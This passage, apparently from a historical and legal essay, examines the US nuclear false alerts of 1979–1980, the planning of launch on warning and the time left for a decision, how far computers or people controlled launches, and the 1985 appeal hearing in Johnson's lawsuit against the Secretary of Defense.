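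Two of the four false alerts began with something the sensors had detected. One was the Soviet training launch near the Kuril Islands in March 1980. The other came on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile due to land 150 nautical miles off the coast. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom at four in the morning. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call including the Secretary of Defense. The officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

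Hart and Goldwater blamed the October alert on a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alert, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had reported that there was no sign of a malfunction and that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object less probable. Odom added that the software should have been able to distinguish such an object from a missile anyway.

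Computer errors caused the other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980. There was at least one earlier case. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute threat assessment conference in June 1978 that ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in the North Dakota radar system. Three serious alerts from computer errors in two years would have been better evidence for Johnson than the much larger figure of 3,703.

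### November 1979: a simulated attack on the real displays

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. SAC and the Pentagon received the same warning because NORAD's system automatically passed on such data. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for Carter. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, and NORAD's staff could not at first tell that it was false.

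Within about a minute, officers at SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD noticed that the sensor data did not match the alarm. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no incoming missiles. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and less than six minutes after the first alarm the participants concluded that the attack was not real.

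Some forces had already moved. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD launched ten fighters and that the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him or the Secretary of Defense. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, said that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's report.

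Newspapers were told that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats a version in which a technician inserted a training tape by mistake. But after four months of tests in NORAD's own inquiry, its commander, General James Hartinger, reported in a letter published by the National Security Archive that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

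The circumstances that allowed it were clearer. NORAD was developing and testing software on the computers that handled real warnings. Its officers told Hart that they had asked for money for a separate test computer and not received it. After the incident, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without telling everyone concerned, and the Air Force built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs for $16 million. The centre began limited work in September 1980.

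*NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) describes two more cases in the meantime in which test data got through. On 5 March 1980 the computer at the new California radar mistook a simulated target for a real one and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during a test at a satellite ground station in Australia, a wrongly set switch caused simulated data to be sent as if it were real. Everyone involved had three days' notice of the second test and was on an open telephone line, so they recognised the error at once. No forces moved in either case. The new precautions had made false data much easier to recognise, though they had not stopped it.

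### June 1980: a chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit in the multiplexer, the device that prepared the messages for transmission, occasionally replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens at the other command posts then showed missile counts such as 2, 200 or 2,020.

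NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing wrong. Its officers also could not see what NORAD was sending to everyone else.

In the first failure, on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, which was too short for anyone to act on. NORAD started a technical investigation. The next failure, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. The table combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the one Brown sent Carter four days later, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

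| Minutes after the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (2:26 a.m. in Washington) | Two submarine-launched missiles at SAC, then 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Less than 2 | SAC's screen cleared shortly afterwards | SAC sent crews to their aircraft to start engines, then had them shut down and stay aboard |
| 6 | 2,020 missiles at SAC | The command posts looked for the source of the data |
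| 12 | 200 missiles at the Pentagon, then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | Nothing from the warning sensors | The Pentagon ended the conference, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater reported that officers at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

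Even so, some of the reactions continued. According to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the President's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off, where the Pentagon's watch officer told its crew to wait. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon had called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the Pacific Command's procedures required it to get its own airborne command post ready whenever such a conference met, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. It stayed up for several hours. Nothing dangerous followed, but the flight is an example of a military reaction continuing after the reason for it had gone.

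The following day engineers added a program to catch the error if it returned. They also went back to running the computers as they had on 3 June, to try to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new program did not catch the error in time. Because the engineers were still using the live system, SAC received another false warning of attack, showing 2,000 ICBMs, and again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD declared almost immediately that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended its alert after seventeen minutes.

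NORAD then switched to a backup computer that did not use the multiplexer. It also made several lasting changes:

- Software now checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- A new display at NORAD showed what the other command posts were receiving.
- Routine line checks no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers left at zero.
- SAC would no longer send crews to their aircraft on any indication whatever. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD paper, explains that SAC would wait until NORAD had enough confidence in the warning or until data came directly from the sensors.

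Investigators blamed the chip after ruling out other causes, including tarnish on its pins, but they could never make it fail again in tests. When Brown reported this to Carter in July, Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. GAO placed more of the blame on the software, which had too few checks on outgoing messages. That explanation is more useful because every large system contains parts that will fail, and a failed part should not be able to produce a readable report of a nuclear attack.

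### Testing a warning system

The accidents of 9 November, 5 and 6 March and 6 June all happened during tests or attempts to find a fault. Engineers can test how a warning system handles an attack only by giving it data that looks like one, and until late 1980 NORAD had nowhere to do this except on its live system.

Johnson's advisers at CPSR addressed the general problem in a paper called "Computer Unreliability and Nuclear War". Eight members of its Madison chapter, seven trained in computer science and one a linguist, completed this version in June 1984, four months after Johnson sued. RISKS Forum published an outline the following year. The paper covered the military's use of computers, the causes of unreliability, artificial intelligence in the military and the implications. Jeff Myers, one of the authors, recommended it for people who did not know much about computing.

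Programmers disagreed about what the difficulty of testing implied. In the same issue of the digest, Martin Moore, who had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, said that neither the missile warning system nor his own program could be tested completely. A full test of his program would mean blowing up a rocket just to test it. He still thought good engineering could make the chance of failure acceptably low. David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from a panel on Reagan's missile defence, was more pessimistic about large programs. He argued that engineers could not know with confidence that such a program met its specification, or that the specification was right.

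The June failures give some support to Parnas. The chip was broken, but the system was also designed to check the line by sending a blank attack warning, and testing the equipment against its specification would not have revealed that weakness. Moore could fairly answer that engineers found and removed it within weeks, and that no one came close to launching a missile.

### Did the safeguards work?

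In their report, Hart and Goldwater wrote that the machines had produced false information but "the human part correctly evaluated it", and they denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from destruction on the ground, and senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left to attack. An opinion piece published by Warrior Maven, a defence website, relies on the report to argue that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated, because no missile attack conference had ever met.

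Brown had taken a similar view of the November incident and told Carter it was reassuring overall. The Department of State (1979) used nearly the same argument in a telegram meant to calm the NATO allies, who were about to decide whether to accept new American missiles in Europe, including the cruise missiles that later led Johnson to sue. That purpose is a reason to read the telegram with caution. It attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert, but according to the National Security Archive, which cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, there was none.

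In June 1980, the day after the third failure in ten days, Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He advised being "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible. Within about a week he suggested that officials tell the public there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. Brown could distrust the computers and still trust the people watching them without contradicting himself, but their success in handling a few false alerts could not justify saying there was no chance of failure.

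The strongest reason for doubt is that the computer errors of November and June were easy to recognise. In both cases the false data entered the system after the sensors, so anyone who checked the satellites or radars could see that they had detected nothing. An error that started in a sensor, or that happened while the Soviet Union was test-launching missiles, would be much harder to recognise. Sagan raised the second possibility, and argued that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes because they were reluctant to admit that the organisation was at fault.

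The Oregon alert of October 1979 started in a sensor, and officers dealt with it partly by waiting until the predicted impact time had passed. Waiting is an excellent way to expose a false warning, but anyone who has to launch before the first warhead arrives cannot wait that long.

Political tension also affects how people read a warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to relatively calm relations with the Soviet Union. The evidence is mixed, because relations were much worse by June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the officers on duty still rejected the false data within minutes. But neither incident happened during a military confrontation, when people would have had other reasons to expect an attack.

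How the alerts reached senior officials is also less certain than the list of conferences suggests. Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A third call, reporting that other warning systems had detected nothing, came one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the President. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and so does the figure of 2,200, because the faulty chip produced twos and zeros. Gates heard the story secondhand. If it is roughly right, a false warning nearly reached Carter without anyone convening the conference meant to include him.

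Repeated false alarms can also make people slow to believe a real one. In November 1979 Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a memorandum released to the National Security Archive that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, since the posts had seemed confused even after deciding that the June data was false. The new rule at SAC reduced the danger of reacting to a false alarm, but it also took up some of the few minutes bombers had to escape.

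GAO testified in September 1985, two months after Johnson's appeal hearing, that NORAD had addressed the faults behind the earlier false events but that such events "have not stopped". Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without causing the forces to go on alert. His account is consistent both with better screening of errors and with the view that nobody could eliminate them.

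### How a small chance accumulates

A danger can be small each time and still become large if it recurs often enough. Suppose that serious alerts continued at the rate of 1979 and 1980, with four in eighteen months. That would be about 27 in ten years and 80 in thirty. Suppose also that each alert had the same chance, *p*, of ending in a mistaken launch, and that no alert affected the next. The chance that one alert ends safely is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is

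1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The values of *p* in this table are invented. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real danger.

| Hypothetical chance per serious alert | Chance of at least one mistaken launch in 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

At this rate of false alerts, a safeguard that works 99 times in 100 would more likely than not fail within thirty years, while one that works 9,999 times in 10,000 would probably go centuries without failing. Whether Johnson's "substantial probability" was justified therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, and the alerts of 1979 and 1980 are not enough to determine it.

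The four serious false alerts all ended safely, but four cases are very little evidence. Even if half of all serious alerts led to a launch, a rate nobody believed, four in a row would end safely one time in sixteen. The 147 conferences about possible threats give a larger sample. If each had carried a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance of getting through them all, so the true risk per conference was probably lower. The 3,703 routine calls are weaker evidence, because most concerned things that no one seriously took for an attack. Counting them would push the apparent limit below 1 in 1,000 without showing much about how a serious alert would end.

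Even the longer record of missiles on alert does not show that the risk was low. When Johnson sued, the United States had kept ICBMs on alert for about 25 years without a mistaken launch. If the risk had been as high as 5 percent a year, the country would have had better than one chance in four of getting through that period without one.

The assumption that *p* stays the same is also doubtful, because repairs should have made later alerts safer and a crisis with the Soviet Union could have made any alert much more dangerous. The alerts of 3 and 6 June came from one fault, so they were not independent.

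A President would order a mistaken launch only if a false warning got past the officers' checks and the President then believed it and decided to fire. If a false warning had a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the officers in a serious alert, and the President then had a 1 in 10 chance of believing it and firing, *p* would be 1 in 1,000. The record provides a little evidence about the first probability, because officers rejected every false warning they examined, but none about the second, because no President had yet had to make that decision.

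## Would computers or people have made the decision to launch?

Johnson's case depended on launch procedures that he could not examine and that officials would not discuss. He alleged that the United States could launch missiles on a warning, that it openly threatened to do so, and that nobody would have time for competent judgment before a launch. Documents declassified since 1984 show that the option existed and that planners had written it into the war plan. They do not support his description of the system as essentially autonomous, but some of the best evidence for his claim about the lack of time comes from the Pentagon's own analysts.

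### What the United States could do and what it planned to do

The Air Force had missiles that could launch quickly well before it had good warning of an attack. It began putting land-based missiles on alert in 1962, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016). That October, its civilian head told President Kennedy in a letter published by the National Security Archive that once the first Minuteman complex was on normal alert, crews would be able to launch all twenty of its missiles in thirty seconds.

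Launch on warning became more practical in the early 1970s, when satellites roughly doubled the warning time. Bruce Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising it a hundred times. Around 1976 the Air Force wanted to demonstrate the capability by firing a Minuteman from a base in California on a signal from a warning satellite. The Deputy Secretary of Defense cancelled the test, perhaps because he thought it too controversial. Pentagon analysts who studied the missile force in 1978 apparently regarded the capability as operational.

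Launch on warning might not have worked in a real attack. In mid-1981 defense officials in the new Reagan administration reviewed the command system and rated the probability that it could assure a launch under attack as "extremely low". In one scenario, Soviet missiles would hit the communications network before anyone could assess the warning, decide and send an order. Johnson's claim that a launch was "certainly possible" still holds, because an order would be more likely to get through in a false alarm than in a real attack. In a false alarm nothing hits the command posts, so the telephones work and the President is alive to give the order.

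Officials acquired the means to launch on warning before they planned to do so. In 1960 planners for the National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would let anyone rely on a warning system alone to launch missiles that could not be called back. A witness said that Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, furiously told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while McNamara held the post. In 1968 planners at SAC considered firing on warning "the best military answer" to one kind of submarine attack on the silos, but called it politically unacceptable. Two years later Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said he hoped no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy.

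By the end of 1975 senior officials were more interested in keeping Soviet leaders uncertain. At a National Security Council meeting that December, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational" on the subject. Four years later planners added the launch-under-attack option to the war plan. Harold Brown accepted it as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, but not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. In a July 1980 directive, President Carter stated that launch on warning was not American policy but required planners to have options for it ready. During the 1980s planners extended the launch-under-attack option to cover bombers and submarines as well as ICBMs.

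The United States did plan for a launch on warning, in that officers had chosen targets and prepared orders. The plan made this an option for the President, but no President in these documents promised to choose it.

Hardly any of this was public when Johnson sued in February 1984. The table's right-hand column gives the year the National Security Archive published each document, except for Reagan's directive, where it gives the year a government panel released it.

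| Date | What officials wrote or did | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | SAC planners favoured firing on warning but thought it politically unacceptable | 2019 |
| 1978 | Pentagon analysts advised against depending on launch under attack | 2019 |
| October 1979 | Planners put a launch-under-attack option into the war plan | 2001 |
| Mid-1981 | Defense officials found the command system too slow to carry it out reliably | 2012 |
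| 1981 | Reagan ordered that the country not rely on launch on warning irrevocably | 2018 |

Johnson did have hints besides the congressional testimony of Generals Ellis and Vessey. Fred Iklé, a former director of the government's arms control agency, attacked launch on warning in the *Washington Post* three weeks after the first false alert of June 1980, then became a senior Pentagon official under Weinberger. In July 1982 the *New York Times* ran an article headed "A Scary Debate Over 'Launch Under Attack'", and in April 1983 it reported that a colonel had raised questions about when the Air Force would fire the MX. Activists had taken up the subject by late 1981, when Science for the People called launch on warning "the Pentagon's computer game".

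Other public sources understated how far planning for launch on warning had progressed. In September 1981 a paper by the Congressional Research Service (1981) presented it as one of nine proposals for dealing with the vulnerability of ICBMs, although it had already been an option in the war plan for almost two years.

Johnson's phrase "openly threatened and certainly possible" was about right on the public evidence. The entry in the war plan would have given him much more concrete evidence for a judge who doubted that working procedures existed. The first declassified document to confirm that entry appeared in the National Security Archive's 2001 collection, seventeen years after he sued.

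### How many minutes were left for a decision

To launch on warning, people had to finish every step within an ICBM's flight time of about thirty minutes. The simplest way to find the time left for a decision is to work backwards from impact.

Sources disagree about how long the final steps took. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, whose study the National Security Archive published, allowed eleven minutes for launch crews to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order. The Air Force had set this interval so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready. The analysts added four minutes for decoding messages and transmitting the command, for a total of fifteen.

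Blair told the Archive that the eleven-minute figure was out of date and that crews in his time needed three minutes at most. Adding the same four minutes for transmission gives a total of seven minutes. RAND analysts also estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President decided.

Borning gives times for the earlier steps. Satellites could detect a missile's burning engine within seconds, and computers needed a few minutes to process the satellite data. The northern radars could detect an ICBM about halfway through its flight.

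| Step | Who or what carried it out | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the launch | Satellites and computers | Seconds, then a few minutes for processing |
| Confirming it | Radars and computers | From about the fifteenth minute of an ICBM's flight |
| Assessing the warning | NORAD's commander and duty officers | Under six minutes in November 1979 |
| Deciding | The President | Whatever was left |
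| Sending the order | Command posts and their communications equipment | About four minutes |
| Launching | Two-person crews | Three minutes (Blair) or eleven (McDonnell Douglas) |

With the shorter estimate, the President had to give the order by the twenty-third minute. If the satellite data was ready by the fifth minute, for example, he and his officers shared eighteen minutes, provided they were willing to act on satellite data alone. In 1970, Commander James Martin, a naval officer, similarly told a government advisory committee that a President would have about twenty minutes to decide whether to launch on warning.

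If they waited for radar to confirm the attack, they had eight minutes to decide. Under the McDonnell Douglas estimate, they had no time, because the order had to go out in the fifteenth minute, just as the radars began to report.

The President would not have had all eight minutes to decide. Officers had to interpret the radar tracks, find him, wake him if necessary, and explain the attack and his options. They could do some of this while waiting for the radars, but they could not brief him on radar confirmation until they had it. The National Security Archive estimated in 2001 that Carter would have had about three to seven minutes if Zbigniew Brzezinski had telephoned him about the false warning of 2,200 missiles. In *The Author Responds*, a letter about present-day policy, the physicist von Hippel (2024) estimated less than ten minutes. Both estimates are consistent with a President who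 insists on radar confirmation.

The times reported for past alerts are at best a rough guide to how long a decision to launch would take. Borning wrote that officers cancelled the alert of 3 June 1980 after three minutes and twelve seconds, but according to official accounts the conference calls continued for about half an hour. Both may be right, since people can become convinced that a warning is false long before they finish checking it. A decision to launch would require them to be equally convinced that the warning was true.

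Official claims about timing also deserve some suspicion. In 1961 McNamara assured Senator Stennis that fifteen minutes was enough to assess a warning, convene the President and his advisers, send an order, and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. The National Security Archive doubted that this was possible, because the large Atlas missiles of the time could not be launched quickly unless crews had already fuelled them.

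### A missile from a submarine

A submarine close to the coast left much less time. William Odom, who received the 4 a.m. call about the false launch off Oregon in October 1979, told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. The defense officials who reviewed the command system in 1981 counted only three and a half minutes from the moment the first missile broke the surface to the attack on the command network, and found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough. The government's lawyer later gave the appeal judges a similar example, with a three-minute flight.

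If a launch took seven minutes from the President's decision, the President would have had to decide three and a half minutes before the Soviet missile left the water, which no President could have done. On these figures, an automatic system could not have launched in time either, unless it also shortened the steps after the decision.

But submarine missiles alone did not require such haste. In the 1970s they were too inaccurate to destroy silos, and they mainly threatened the people and equipment that would send the launch order. SAC's planners also worried that nuclear explosions above the silos might stop the missiles inside from leaving, an attack they called "pindown". The silos would still survive until the ICBMs arrived, so somebody might have twenty minutes to launch. The problem was who would make that decision if the first explosions had killed the President or cut him off.

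The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that a chain of succession exists if the President is incapacitated. In 1978, the Pentagon's analysts thought launch under attack would require a way to pass authority quickly to a "properly briefed and survivable figure" if communications with the President failed. A launch on that person's order would fit the charge in Johnson's second suit, that subordinates would be using powers that belonged to the President. It would not fit his description of a computer declaring war, because a human would have given the order.

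### Deciding, or only agreeing with the computer

The official answer to Johnson was that people controlled the whole process. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "at every step of the process, experienced trained personnel evaluate and make judgments", and that only those people could direct any action in response to a warning. The senators also wanted the officers who judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it, so that nobody had to do both under extreme pressure. Henry Kissinger had similarly told colleagues in 1975 that command arrangements could ensure that no missile was launched without presidential authority.

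This seems correct as a description of the equipment. No document in the National Security Archive collection describes a machine that could launch American missiles without a human order. If Johnson meant such a machine by "essentially autonomous", he was wrong.

He had a better argument, which depends on the word "competent" in his complaint. Suppose a bank requires an officer to sign every loan but gives her only ten seconds and a computer's score for each one. The bank can truthfully say that no computer lends money, but the score determines who gets a loan because she has no way to discover that it is wrong. Johnson claimed that a President with a few minutes and a report from the warning system would be in the same position, with formal authority over the decision but unable to judge it effectively.

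Whether the President would be the one deciding depends on whether anyone in the chain could get information that did not come from the computer, and on whether he could realistically refuse to launch.

In 1978, Pentagon analysts wrote that a President could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They said he and his possible successors would need to know the warning system thoroughly in advance, since there would be no time to explain its weaknesses during an attack. A review panel had been more pessimistic in 1970. It thought it possible that no President could be sure an attack was in progress without confirmation of nuclear explosions. A launch on warning would be ordered without that confirmation.

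An incident in October 1960 shows why a confident computer report is not enough to justify a launch. Borning recounts that the warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The new radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. The percentage was worthless because the radar's designers had not accounted for the moon. A person who could only ratify the report would have had what looked like overwhelming evidence of an attack. But nobody launched anything, so the incident also supports the government's faith in human checks.

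After the memorandum's release, Time quoted Harold Brown's 1980 assurance that nobody would act irreversibly on ambiguous computer data. That assurance does not cover a case like the moon alert, which was wrong but unambiguous.

### What human assessment could add

Officers checked the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 against the sensors and rejected them, which is the best evidence that they did more than approve what the computers reported. Borning, one of the most careful critics of launch on warning, agreed that human judgment had been essential and that the procedures had given people enough time to use it.

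This kind of check is very powerful when the two sensors are independent. In 1969 a White House analyst wrote that the new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Suppose the radars produced ten a year, a figure invented here for illustration. A radar error could confirm the satellite's false alarm only if both came within about the same quarter of an hour. A year contains roughly 35,000 quarter-hours, so the two would coincide by chance about once in 3,500 years. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms "infinitesimal".

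The calculation works only if the errors are independent, and they could be linked in several ways. Both kinds of sensor can detect the same harmless Soviet launch. A fault at NORAD could affect data from several sensors after they had reported correctly. Borning also described a growing use of "data fusion", in which computers merge many sources into a single picture because people can no longer do it fast enough. An officer looking at such a picture may see an apparently consistent attack without being able to tell whether two sensors agreed or the program made them appear to.

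Waiting for radar confirmation also uses half of an ICBM's flight time, so officers who waited in order to guard against a false warning would leave the President the least time to think during a real attack.

People can also make mistakes in combining evidence, especially in a crisis. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports that unidentified jets were over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria, a British bomber had been shot down there, and a Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then meant a massive nuclear attack.

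All four reports were wrong or described something harmless. The supposed jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Borning took the example from the political scientist Paul Bracken and used it to argue that unrelated events can look like parts of a pattern when people already expect trouble. The example supports Johnson's doubts about judgment under pressure, but it also weakens his case for focusing on computers, since most of the errors in 1956 seem to have come from people.

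Borning thought that if the United States adopted launch on warning, it would almost certainly activate the policy only in a crisis. That would prevent a faulty chip from starting a war at a calm time. But the policy would then be in effect when officers were least inclined to dismiss a warning, and when a mistake on one side was most likely to alarm the other. Hart and Goldwater were concerned about training. They saw that officers under great strain needed checklists, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation, and asked whether crews had learned when to put the list aside and think.

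### The President's freedom to wait

Unlike the bank officer, a President who distrusted a warning had a good alternative. He could send up the bombers and ride out the attack, knowing that the submarines at sea would survive and could still destroy much of the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts favoured having the technical means to launch quickly, for its deterrent value, but they concluded in 1975 that saving the ICBMs was not important enough to require a quick launch. Reagan likewise directed that the United States not rely irrevocably on launch on warning.

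The strongest reply to Johnson is that a President who can refuse to launch with bearable military losses is not simply a step in a computer's procedure. The time limit applied only to launching on warning, since he could also retaliate after an attack at whatever speed the surviving commanders could manage.

In practice the President might not have felt free to choose. A study of nuclear targeting for the Carter administration warned of forcing him into a "use or lose" decision, in which he must fire the missiles at once or expect to lose them. Von Hippel argues that the military command responsible for nuclear weapons would put pressure on a President once it believed an attack was real. He distinguishes an authorised but mistaken launch from an unauthorised one. Codes and command arrangements of the kind Kissinger had in mind protect against a rogue officer, but not against a President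 who believes a false warning.

A President can make a real decision to wait in thirty seconds, because he needs very little information to do so. To launch, he needs to know that the attack is happening, and he would have only a few minutes to learn this from people who had themselves learned it from sensors and computers. Johnson could therefore accept that a President was free to refuse and still say that a President who agreed to launch would be relying on a judgment that nobody had had time to make properly.

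Johnson's allegation about time was correct for a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, and defense officials had secretly reached much the same conclusion. The allegation is harder to judge for an ICBM attack. Eighteen minutes with satellite data, or eight with radar as well, is enough for trained officers to catch many errors, and they had caught several, but it is very little time to persuade a President that a warning is true. A judge who had heard all this evidence could reasonably have found that people would make the decision to launch, but would make it badly.

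### Johnson on the launch crews' computers

In June 1989, seven weeks after suing SAC's chain of command, Johnson wrote to the RISKS Forum about how missile crews received launch orders. The Air Force was planning a $507 million upgrade of its launch control centres called Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting, or REACT. Orders reached the two-person crews by low-frequency radio, by satellite and over a digital network, and the crews checked them by hand against secure code books. Under REACT, a computer would sort through duplicate messages, authenticate the orders and show the result on a screen. An electronic link would then pass the orders and any target changes to the equipment that controlled the missiles.

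An Air Force official promised that "man will remain in the loop". Colonel Michael Mazzaro, who managed part of the program, said the program was nothing like *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into the Pentagon's computers and sets off a nuclear alert.

Johnson called the upgrade "another relentless turn of the hair-trigger screw". He also mentioned a new radio network for sending launch orders, whose first 56 stations were nearly finished. He asked why, with relations between Washington and Moscow improving, SAC needed to cut its standing response time from more than a minute to less than one, and whether anyone was seriously weighing the risks.

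Blair was a leading critic of launch on warning, but he was less worried about REACT. He thought it would somewhat reduce human judgment in the launch centres, with minimal effect because people at NORAD or in the national leadership made most of the important judgments. The time budget supports his view, because a minute saved at the end of the process could in principle give the President an extra minute, depending on how commanders chose to use the time.

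Johnson's worry makes more sense if the danger is a false order rather than a false warning, as with the mistaken computer prompt he described in his new suit. Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, wrote that both superpowers' systems rested on the assumption that everything would work when it was supposed to and that nothing would happen until it was supposed to. REACT helped with the first part by making crews faster, while the slow check against a code book helped with the second by giving two people a chance to notice that something was wrong with a message.

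A random fault was very unlikely to produce a correctly coded launch order. Faulty software could more plausibly have marked an invalid message as authentic. A crew with a code book might have caught that error, but a crew that used the computer to authenticate its orders would have had only the screen to rely on.

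## What happened when the first suit reached the courts in 1984 and 1985?

The district court dismissed Johnson's complaint on 18 July 1984, twenty weeks after he filed it. Weinberger had not answered the complaint, so he had neither admitted nor denied its claims. When the appeal came up a year later, both sides' lawyers described the ruling similarly. Claudia Brisson, who now represented Johnson, said the lower court had found the complaint not justiciable. John Penrose, the Assistant United States Attorney who represented Weinberger, said the ground was the political question doctrine. Neither said which of the six signs of a political question in *Baker v. Carr* the trial judge had relied on.

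Judges Ferguson, Norris and Wiggins of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in San Francisco on 10 July 1985. Johnson posted a transcript on Stanford's bulletin boards six weeks later. The transcript was too long for the RISKS Forum to print, so the forum's moderator, Peter Neumann, told readers where to find it.

The transcript of the hearing is not fully reliable. One judge began by warning everyone that the acoustics were terrible and that the object in front of them was not a microphone. The typist heard "a time of peace" as "atomic peace", left gaps, and added corrections in brackets. The typist also labelled every question from the bench "the court", so a reader usually cannot tell which judge was speaking, or whether a friendly question and a hostile one came from the same judge.

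### Whether the capability existed

The court said that, as it read the complaint, Johnson was not alleging that a launch-on-warning capability existed. "Oh, we are," Brisson replied. The court asked whether the capability existed at that moment or whether the government was only spending money to develop it. She repeated the complaint's wording, that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible". The court answered that anything was possible and that it needed something more concrete.

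Her next answers made things worse. She agreed that the capability was being developed and might be implemented later. When the court added that it was not implemented yet, she said "No", which could mean that the court was right or that it was wrong. She then said that the capability did exist, because the equipment was in place and only orders and procedures determined how the military would use it. She added that Johnson might have to amend his complaint to make that clear.

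The complaint was partly to blame, because it was inconsistent about whether the capability already existed. In the fourth paragraph, Johnson wrote that the capability "is now subject to" too short a response time, which makes sense only if it already existed. In the seventh, he described the danger to himself as coming from "the threat of implementation", as if implementation lay in the future.

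This mattered because even when judges assume that a complaint's factual claims are true, the complaint must still make such claims, and "certainly possible" barely counts as one. Courts also avoid ruling on plans that officials may yet abandon. The two members of Congress in the Greenham Common case had lost because their dispute was not ripe, and a suit about a weapons capability still under development could fail for the same reason.

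Brisson was right on the facts. Planners had put a launch-under-attack option into the war plan almost six years earlier, but that was still secret. Penrose avoided confirming it, saying that Congress was funding the capability "if in fact" the military was acquiring it. The early dismissal helped him, because a defendant who answers a complaint must admit each allegation, deny it, or say that he doesn't know enough to do either. The Secretary of Defense could hardly have claimed not to know whether he was able to launch missiles on a warning, although he might have refused to answer on grounds of secrecy.

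### What a declaration would have done

The court also had trouble finding out what Johnson wanted. Brisson first said that the executive should "basically" renounce the capability. When the court asked whether the decree would tell Congress to do something, she said it would declare the President's threat and his orders unconstitutional. The court then asked whether she wanted an injunction to stop the executive from implementing "what is now only a discussion". She answered "Yes", but immediately added that Johnson wanted a declaratory judgment and "not at this time an injunction".

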